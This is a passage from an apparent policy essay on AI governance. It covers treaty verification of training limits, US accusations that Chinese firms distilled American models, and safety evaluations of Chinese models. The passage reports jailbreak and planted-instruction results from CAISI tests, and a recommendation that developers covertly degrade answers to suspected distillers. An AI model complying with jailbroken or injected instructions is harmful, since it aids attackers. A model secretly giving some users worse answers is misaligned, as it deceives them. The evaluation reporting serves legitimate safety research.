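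The two schemes also differ in which projects they would stop. Under MAIM, each state decides which projects threaten it, so a state might ignore a reckless project in a country it trusted. MIRI's draft would forbid that project too, so it better suits anyone who mainly fears losing control of AI. Its disadvantage is that the United States and China would both have to agree to it.

### How anyone would detect a breach

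Chips are the easiest part of AI development to count. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the main processors, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore record most new chips as they left. For chips already in use, Scher and colleagues would compare owners' declarations with sales records, electricity use and satellite images. The difficulty depends on the size of the cluster:

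| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach the 10²⁴ limit | Expected registration | What would help foreign inspectors most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellite images, electricity use, sales records, site inspections |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | The same |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records and site inspections, with some help from satellites |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Sales records and site inspections |
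| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Sales records |

One H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city. Its owner could disguise it as an aluminium smelter, so Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to check smelters. Small clusters are much harder to find, but someone with 16 chips would need two years to break the limit.

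Sales records have a large gap. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. If a government put 100,000 of them in one place, the building would be visible in satellite images. It could instead spread them over a hundred sites, but would then have to train a single model across all of them. This would be inefficient today because current methods need fast connections between chips, but better methods for training across distant sites would remove this obstacle.

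Finding a data centre does not show what it is used for, because the same chips can run existing models, which the draft allows, and train new ones, which it may prohibit. Inspectors could slow the connections between groups of chips so that the owner could run models but not train large ones. They could also repeat a sample of the declared work to check that the results matched. Chips might eventually report how they were being used, but Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site continuously, or the owner would have to switch off any chips the inspectors could not check.

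Bans on research are even harder to verify, because a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new approach without attracting notice. Without such a ban, though, better algorithms would undermine the limits on chips. The computing needed to reach a given ability has been falling about threefold each year, and at that rate a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve after three years what had previously taken 27 times as much. In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher called verifying research bans one of the weak points in the plan, and said it was unclear whether governments could find smaller data centres.

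The draft therefore relies on people who know about a secret project to report it. It would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer asylum to them and their families. Even a closely guarded project needs technicians and suppliers, and some of them might fear superintelligence. A leak is least likely inside a military programme in a repressive state, where foreign spies also find it hardest to work.

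Delay could also make the plan harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that existing models could not obviously do much to advance superintelligence, so inspectors could mostly ignore how people used them. Once models can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors would have to check how people use them as well as how they are trained, and Scher and colleagues do not know how hard that would be. Since 2025, developers have given AI a larger share of their research.

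### War from a false alarm

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* accused Yudkowsky of asking readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his proposal might cause. The risk that enforcement leads to war is greatest when the evidence is poor. Scher and colleagues cite the West's pressure on Iraq in the 1990s, including the 1998 bombing campaign, as a precedent for protective actions. But in 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over stockpiles of banned weapons that turned out not to exist.

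Sabotage can also produce false alarms. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong unpredictably, which makes sabotage easier to hide. That unpredictability could also lead a government to mistake an ordinary fault for an attack and retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree in advance on what each step of escalation means, put data centres far from cities and use cyberattacks before missiles. They would also use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that is only running a chatbot.

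*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions how long the gentler methods would last, because better surveillance and stronger computer security could make covert sabotage impossible. Deterrence would then depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes and would be dangerously unstable. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, add that a stable standoff requires each side to be able to see and sabotage what the other is doing. A state that expected to lose either ability would have a reason to attack early.

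MIRI replies that its draft agreement would make war less likely. Governments that came to fear superintelligence might attack rival projects even without the agreement, and the draft would give them inspections, deadlines and sanctions to try first. Scher and colleagues also set the training limit below the level they expect to be dangerous, so a first breach would usually leave time to ask questions. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would cross the limit in about three hours but would need nearly four months for a run a thousand times larger.

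This answer works well for disputes between members, who have agreed to admit inspectors, but less well for a non-party that refuses them. Foreign governments would then have to rely on satellite images, intercepted messages and perhaps a defector, which might not show whether a large data centre was training a new model or serving customers. They could run out of peaceful options before they found out.

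### Whether the great powers would exempt themselves

The draft's limits on training apply to the United States and China as much as to anyone else. In that respect, the draft is fairer than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five states keep their weapons while others gave up the right to build them. Because the United States and China lead in AI, they would also have to abandon the most valuable projects.

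China and the United States would still judge compliance, including their own. The council must agree by consensus to inspect a suspected site, so either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. Either could apparently also block a finding that it had violated the agreement or misused force. A laboratory in France would need both countries' approval for a medium-sized training run, but France would have no vote. The draft also allows less intrusive checks at military and intelligence sites, although Yudkowsky had wanted no exception for militaries. Scher and colleagues admit that unequal checks could damage the agreement if other countries thought they were unfair.

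They defend this arrangement as realistic, because neither power would let an international agency decide whether its rival was cheating. Each would therefore do its own verification with its spies and satellites, and would also receive everything the inspectors learned. The council's veto could not stop either power from acting on what it found. The result between Washington and Beijing would be something close to MAIM, with better information and an agreed limit. The September sketch is more even-handed in principle because it uses majority votes, but a nuclear power could refuse to admit the inspectors.

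The United States and China would first have to want a deal. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that they could make one without trust, but that restraint is rational only if each is confident that the other is constrained too. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any arrangement that keeps it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to use the threat of throttling to get a deal that binds both countries. AI was on the agenda when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026 (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). The two governments agreed to discuss AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel, according to Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). MIRI's path to a treaty includes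 similar channels early on, well before any limits on training.

### Whether anyone can bind a state that never joined

Treaties bind only the states that accept them, so Scher and colleagues need another legal basis for attacking a state that has not joined. They appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, and argue that the threat may develop too fast for states to wait until it materialises. But Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. Only parties to the treaty would have promised not to treat protective actions as aggression, so a non-party could reasonably call an airstrike on its data centre an act of war.

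In practice the coalition would try to make joining attractive. MIRI suggests offering members access to shared computing clusters and helping poorer countries pay for monitoring. A state can also accept the rules without signing. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has said it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors. Scher and colleagues propose the same arrangement for AI, which would be essential given TSMC's role in chipmaking.

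MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how to deal with states that still refuse to follow the rules. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and suffered severe sanctions, while other states repeatedly sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea built its weapons anyway, but they credit the treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states down, even though four countries acquired weapons outside it. By their own reasoning, a similar record on superintelligence would be a total failure, because they think a single superintelligence would be enough to kill everyone.

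MIRI answers that holdouts would lack the chips, because very few companies can make them and outsiders would find the supply chain extremely hard to copy. If the United States, China and their close allies all took part, it would be "virtually impossible" for an outsider to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. Any chips the outsider already had would wear out or become obsolete. This would probably stop a small, poor state for some years, but it would do much less against a large country that already had many chips, and it would not work if China stayed outside. MIRI accepts that a pause without global coverage could not eliminate the risk, and that research in countries outside the agreement could eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips.

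## Third view: the irresponsible developers are in rival states

Many American officials, legislators and company leaders think the most irresponsible AI developers are Chinese companies, which they say copy American models, skip the safeguards and answer to an authoritarian government. They would not rely on a treaty with China to keep their country safe. They think democracies must stay ahead and deny those companies the means to catch up.

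The fullest statement of this case by a company is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). A company that distils a stronger model can acquire abilities for a fraction of what they cost to develop. American developers build in protections against uses such as making a biological weapon, and a copied model is unlikely to keep them. If the copier then lets anyone download the model, no government can contain it. An authoritarian state could also use it for hacking, disinformation and mass surveillance. Anthropic also disputes that Chinese progress proves export controls have failed. It says much of this progress came from copying, and that large-scale copying itself requires advanced chips.

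Supporters add that a lead gives developers time to be cautious, since no American company could easily pause with a rival just behind it. Dario Amodei has argued since 2024 that a coalition of democracies should secure a clear advantage and then offer other countries a share of the benefits.

The case combines three charges, which need different evidence:

- **Theft:** Chinese companies took the outputs of American models without permission.
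- **Weak safety:** they release models that readily help people to do harm.
- **Military or repressive use:** their work strengthens the Chinese armed forces, censors or police.

Any of these can be true without the others. A company could copy a model and then add good safeguards, or develop a dangerous model on its own. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them from a military academy, described an intelligence tool they had built on Llama, which Meta had given away.

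### How Chinese companies came to be singled out

The US Commerce Department put the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, on its Entity List in January 2025. American companies need a licence to export controlled goods to anyone on the list. The department said it listed Zhipu because the company's research helped modernise China's military.

A few days later DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public model. DeepSeek had reported that training V3, the model on which it built R1, cost about $5.6 million. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, as investors wondered whether AI companies would need so many chips. Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry, and OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

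Italy's data protection authority soon blocked the DeepSeek app, while Taiwan, Australia and the state of Texas banned it from government devices. These authorities were mainly worried about users' data, which DeepSeek stores in China. That concern is sensible for an app on an official's phone, but it has little to do with how DeepSeek develops its models. Someone who runs a downloaded copy of a model on their own computer need not send DeepSeek any data.

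In March 2025 the Commerce Department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and several subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur to the Entity List, but not DeepSeek. A month later a House of Representatives committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report accusing DeepSeek of passing Americans' data to China, shaping answers to suit the party, copying American models and using restricted Nvidia chips.

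In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it told senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

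By then the White House had taken up the accusation. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in an April memo that foreign actors, mainly in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale. He also claimed that these actors could strip out the guardrails that keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July he accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, one of Anthropic's most powerful models, to develop its own model, Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Researchers quickly objected that he had shown no evidence, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026).

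### The joint advisory of 8 September 2026

The US government's most detailed accusation is in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, its agencies for signals intelligence, cybersecurity and federal policing. The agencies allege that six Chinese companies extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models in millions of exchanges. They say this began by late 2024 and is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

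| Company | Period | American models allegedly distilled | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok | To train R1 and V3 in reasoning, legal work, writing and acting as agents |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 or earlier | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok | To improve Kimi K2 and K3 in software engineering and mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude and GPT-5 | To improve its Qwen models in software engineering, customer service and image creation |
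| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini | To improve its M2 model in reasoning and software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 | To improve its Step 4 model in coding and acting as an agent |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | To develop step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies concede that distillation is "a legitimate and useful technique in AI research". Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The agencies complain that the Chinese companies distilled other companies' models on a huge scale, in breach of the terms of use. They say the Chinese companies hid this by spreading their requests across many accounts and resellers.

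Some American companies wanted to protect distillation as a technique. In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face urged policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unauthorised extraction, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). They wanted specific legal and commercial remedies for unauthorised extraction instead of sweeping restrictions.

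Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, complain that the agencies provided no evidence. The agencies described at length how the traffic behaved, but readers largely have to trust them that the named companies were behind it. Anthropic had explained more in February, when it said it traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also alleged that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. These are good grounds for suspicion, although only Anthropic and its partners hold the records.

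The advisory also has mistakes that should make readers cautious about its details. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but those models came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have had later versions of V3 in mind, but then the period they gave is wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. It also includes one Google image model twice, under its official name and its nickname.

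It is harder to judge whether distillation was the "core" of these companies' work. Ten billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek first trained V3. But developers use far less data, and much better data, when they later teach a model to reason and follow instructions. DeepSeek described fine-tuning R1 on about 800,000 examples. Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. That many exchanges is enough to help considerably at that stage, but it doesn't show that the companies could have done little without them.

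The agencies call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data that DeepSeek allegedly took. DeepSeek had said that the figure covered 2.788 million hours of chip time for the final training, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and excluded earlier research and experiments. Many commentators mistook the figure for the full cost of the model.

The agencies say only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that they present this as an inference and give no direct evidence that the state directed anything. The advisory therefore supports accusing six companies much better than it supports accusing China.

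It imposed no penalty, so it was an informal label and not a designation, but it could still affect people who use American models. The agencies recommended that developers detect suspicious accounts, share what they learn and subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers. According to SecureWorld, the agencies advised against telling account holders about the change, because a distiller could then find a way around it. A legitimate customer wrongly suspected of distillation might get worse answers without knowing there was an accusation to contest.

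### China's reply and the companies' denials

On 9 September China's Commerce Ministry said that the allegations had "neither a factual nor a legal basis". In Sinocism's translation, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), the ministry calls distillation a neutral method that developers use worldwide, and says American companies have distilled many Chinese models themselves. It accused Washington of using security agencies to protect a few companies' profits and to endorse unfair terms of use, such as broad geographic restrictions. It said China was willing to discuss the matter, but would take countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

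The foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). She addressed none of the allegations about particular companies, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026).

The Commerce Ministry's charge of double standards is only partly convincing, because using a model with permission is different from using it without. Many Chinese developers publish their models under licences that permit others to build on them, but Anthropic forbids the use of Claude to train competing models and does not sell access to it in China.

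The ministry has a stronger case when it says that the accusations lack a legal basis. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation as an offence. The agencies' clearest evidence was of a breach of private companies' terms of use. American developers would also be awkward plaintiffs. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that artists, authors and publishers are suing them for training models on their work without permission.

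In July the ministry had denied that Chinese companies distilled American models at all, while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) identifies that statement as the government's first direct response to the accusation about Kimi K3. Both claims could be true, but the denial is harder to believe if distillation is as widespread as the ministry said.

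None of the six companies immediately responded to the advisory, according to Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026). The closest thing to a denial from Moonshot was a joke in July by an employee, Randy Xia. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes him as saying that Anthropic had released Fable on 1 July and Moonshot had launched K3 on 15 July. He said that distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness world record.

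His argument has two weaknesses. Moonshot may have had access to Fable before 1 July, because on that date Anthropic was restoring its most advanced models, which the US government had ordered it to withdraw in June. Moonshot could also have used Fable's answers only to improve a nearly finished model, which takes much less time than training one from scratch.

DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge. When its researchers published a paper on R1 in *Nature* in September 2025, they told the journal's referees that they had not trained the model on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that V3 had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by other AI systems. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI continued its accusations and extended them to Moonshot on 30 September 2026.

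### How safe Chinese models are

The best public evidence for the safety charge comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. In 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. It found that the best American model solved over 20% more software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model, and that one American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

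The gap in safety was much wider. CAISI used a jailbreak, a way of wording a request that tricks a model into ignoring its safety training. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests worded this way, compared with 8% for the American models. When working as an agent, DeepSeek's R1-0528 was also 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives slightly different jailbreak results from the same evaluation, 95–100% compared with 5–12%.

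The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, is also responsible for export controls and for promoting American industry. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", GovCon Exec reported. But the department did not invent the tests, and others have reached similar results. In May 2026, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that the safeguards of the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed almost completely.

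CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own computers, according to TechRepublic, so the tests did not include any filters that DeepSeek adds to its online service. The results are a fair test of a model that anyone can download, but a poor guide to what a user of DeepSeek's app can get from it.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models. It later published a "CCP alignment score" in its evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Both measures concern political bias and censorship, which are good reasons for a newspaper or a school to avoid a model but do not make it more useful to someone planning an attack.

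Safeguards also vary among Chinese companies. When CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in 2026, it called the results "mixed". The model helped with hacking and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. But it seemed better at resisting jailbreaks and planted instructions than other Chinese models CAISI had tested. CAISI cautioned that users can get around the safeguards of any open model they run themselves. This is equally true of American open models, so part of the problem is open release, regardless of the developer's country.

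The harm that weak safeguards can do depends on a model's abilities. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, GLM-5.2 averaged 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. The American models also had stronger safeguards. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* (2026), American and British testers concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

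That is limited comfort, because developers cannot withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it. The UK AI Security Institute warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In September, Anthropic said Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking, Ruberry reports.

The Decoder also suggests that K3 may be weak at hacking because Moonshot trained it mostly on Claude's answers about other subjects. If so, the theft charge weakens the safety charge. A distiller can copy only what the original model outputs, so Claude's refusals would have kept some dangerous knowledge out of K3.

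### What Chinese developers publish, test and pledge

Chinese developers have some safety rules. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments drawn up by China's AI Industry Alliance, which has close ties to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers, protect data and be more open about their work. The text resembles the Seoul commitments in many respects but lacks the central Seoul promise to hold back models that are too dangerous.

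Zhipu also signed the Seoul commitments, and two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. In 2025 METR counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks, and none of these three was among them. IBM, the French company Mistral and South Korea's Samsung had signed the same commitments and were not in the count either. Campaigners have also given failing grades to developers in three regions.

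A Chinese national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. It covers many of the dangers that concern Western safety researchers, including loss of human control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The 2025 version also discusses the risks of open models. The framework is guidance, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law.

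China's binding rules are stricter than America's in one respect. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a government security assessment before offering many kinds of chatbot to the Chinese public, whereas federal review in the United States is voluntary. Under the accompanying standard, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. But many of the risks on its list are political, such as undermining the socialist system, so a company can work hard to comply without making its model much less useful to a hacker.

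Some Chinese organisations do test for more dangerous abilities. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published a framework in 2025 with warning levels for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and used it to assess Chinese and foreign models. DeepSeek included safety tests in its Nature paper. It rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as an older OpenAI model's, and said a separate risk-control system made its own service much safer. People who download R1 do not automatically get that system, which is consistent with the model's poor results when CAISI tested it without one.

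The safety charge is therefore strongest against particular releases, above all DeepSeek's. The available tests do not support extending it to every Chinese developer, and they provide little evidence of whether the companies were careless or considered the risk acceptable.

### Military and repressive use

A company can stop theft and strengthen weak safeguards, but the military charge depends largely on the government under which it works. Since 2022, the United States has justified its controls on chips for China mainly on military grounds.

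There is little public evidence about individual companies. In June 2025 an unnamed State Department official said that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services. The official cited more than 150 mentions of the company in procurement records of the armed forces and related organisations. Such records show that the military wants to use DeepSeek's models, but not that the company helped, since anyone can download the models.

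The evidence of censorship is more direct. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe" answers to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. It thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer users away from these subjects. DeepSeek would have had to censor these subjects anyway to offer its service in China.

Supporters of the third view object to the Chinese government, which can demand a company's help and faces no independent court or free press at home. They cannot object to military work as such, because American developers also work for their country's armed forces and intelligence agencies. Someone who accepts this argument has reason to deny chips even to a careful Chinese developer that never copied anything. The company could not change that by publishing a safety framework or passing CAISI's tests, because the objection is to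 its government and not to its conduct.

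## Fourth view: the label serves those who apply it

If a careful Chinese developer cannot lose the label by behaving well, the label may not really be about safety. A fourth view is that accusations of irresponsibility mostly serve the people who make them. Some investors and developers say leading companies use safety rules to hold back competitors. China's government says powerful states condemn others for things they do themselves. Several scholars argue that talk of a race against a reckless opponent helps to start that race and gives companies an excuse to escape rules at home.

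These critics are not allies, since the scholars also criticise David Sacks, who made the best-known accusation against a company and is a prominent advocate of racing China.

### Safety rules as a weapon against competitors

On 14 October 2025 Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, also quotes him as calling Anthropic "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

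Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees. Sacks used the term slightly differently, to mean that Anthropic was frightening legislators into passing rules that it could afford and smaller companies could not. Such a strategy can work because much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on a company's size. Suppose that tests, paperwork and lawyers cost $5 million a year. Anthropic, whose revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with annual revenue of $10 million would spend half.

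Developers of open models also object that a rule requiring developers to monitor users or shut a model down could in effect prohibit open release. A company can watch for misuse, block accounts and withdraw a model if it offers the model only through its own service, but not once people have downloaded it. Open-model developers feared that SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have this effect. Legislators limited its shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control, but a developer could still have been liable for harm done with versions that other people had modified.

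In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. That month he signed a statement, organised by Mozilla, that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. Meta was then the leading American developer of open models, so it had as much at stake as the companies whose heads he accused.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Sacks a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He noted that California's SB 53 exempts smaller companies, and said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. He would have preferred a single federal standard, but thought AI was moving too fast to wait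 for Congress. Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

A company trying to crush small competitors would be unlikely to ask legislators to exempt them. The point about customers is weaker, because the start-ups that build products on Claude are not the ones training models to compete with it. Neither point fully answers the objection from open-model developers, some of which are as large as Meta. However, SB 53 mainly requires a company to publish a safety framework and follow it, which an open-model developer can do.

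A rule can also burden open developers more because open release carries more risk. The British testers who warned about Kimi K3 do not sell a competing model. If a developer cannot withdraw a dangerous model, it is reasonable to ask for more testing before release. Critics would have a better case against a rule that imposed the same burden on an open model with no dangerous abilities.

A year after Sacks's attack, Anthropic faced almost the opposite complaint. A leaked bill that it had drafted for Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, listed the bill among decisions that he thought contradicted Anthropic's reputation for safety. Another was its decision to drop its unilateral commitment to pause if stated safeguards were not in place. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces Amodei's reply,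 in which he admitted some mistakes but listed steps that had cost Anthropic money. These included its support for SB 53, strict filters on biology questions, a delay to its Mythos model, its refusal to sell to Chinese companies and its dispute with the Pentagon.

Mowshowitz, a commentator who often criticises Anthropic, agrees that these steps were expensive, though he thinks other considerations forced the company to take several of them. Amodei also listed Anthropic's support for export controls, but that is weaker evidence of sacrifice, since Anthropic does not sell chips and the controls hold back its foreign competitors. On the whole, the record fits a company that accepts some costly rules and also tries to shape the law to suit itself, not Sacks's picture of one that wants as much regulation as it can get.

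Opponents of regulation have interests too. In May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI supported a voluntary plan for developers to give national security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Sacks, who had left his government post in March, lobbied against it alongside Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. Sacks feared that the plan would become a licensing system in practice. Trump postponed the executive order for the plan and signed a similar one in June, with the period cut to 30 days. Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that develop advanced models, so anyone who discounts Anthropic's support for testing because of its commercial interests should discount their opposition for the same reason.

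### Powerful states that exempt themselves

In 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard", as quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Bessent comes close to conceding the geopolitical criticism, because if safety means American leadership, the United States meets the standard automatically and no other country can.

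China has objected to this attitude for years. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that in 2023 China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and building "exclusive small clubs". Chinese officials describe American export controls in similar terms, and the Commerce Ministry repeated the charge of double standards in its reply to the distillation advisory.

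China has also offered an alternative. In July 2025, three days after the White House published a plan that opened by declaring a race for "global dominance", China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) called for global solidarity. Its thirteen points include:

- respect for national sovereignty and for differences in countries' development;
- help for poorer countries to build data centres, train staff and use AI;
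- open-source communities and fewer barriers to technology;
- the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI;
- risk assessments, graded safety rules, shared information about threats and mutual recognition of safety tests.

The plan has no capability thresholds, prohibited experiments or penalties, so nobody could be called rogue for breaching it. That may appeal to governments that expect to be called rogue, but the plan would do nothing to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

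At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, as China Daily reported in *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China* reports that he warned delegates, many from developing countries, about an AI "monopoly". Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the organisation, which is based in Shanghai, on 16 July 2026. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries.

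Members have practical reasons to join. Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and a Chinese weather-warning system for thirty nations. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power. The immediate problem for a government like his is a shortage of AI, whereas American and European safety rules mostly address the dangers of models that Cambodia cannot build.

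Many countries have had little say in those rules. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body found that seven rich countries had joined all seven of the non-UN international AI initiatives it examined, while 118 countries had joined none. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes AI governance as fragmented and "under-representative". MIRI's draft treaty, with its council of two, would concentrate authority even further.

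Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, and Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, wrote in The Wire China that the international network of government AI safety institutes did not include Chinese institutions. In February 2025, Chinese experts launched their own counterpart with government support. It is somewhat unfair to keep a country out of the bodies that write safety standards and then treat its absence as a sign of irresponsibility.

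The United States has declined to join several international statements. In February 2025 about sixty countries, including China, endorsed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and warned that authoritarian regimes were using AI to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. In September, Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

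These refusals weaken any American claim to represent an agreed international standard, but they are poor evidence that the United States is reckless. The Paris declaration was not binding and said little about severe dangers, so a government could sign it without making any model safer. China has also been selective, since it did not endorse a 2024 statement on military AI that the United States supported. Neither country endorsed the next one, in February 2026.

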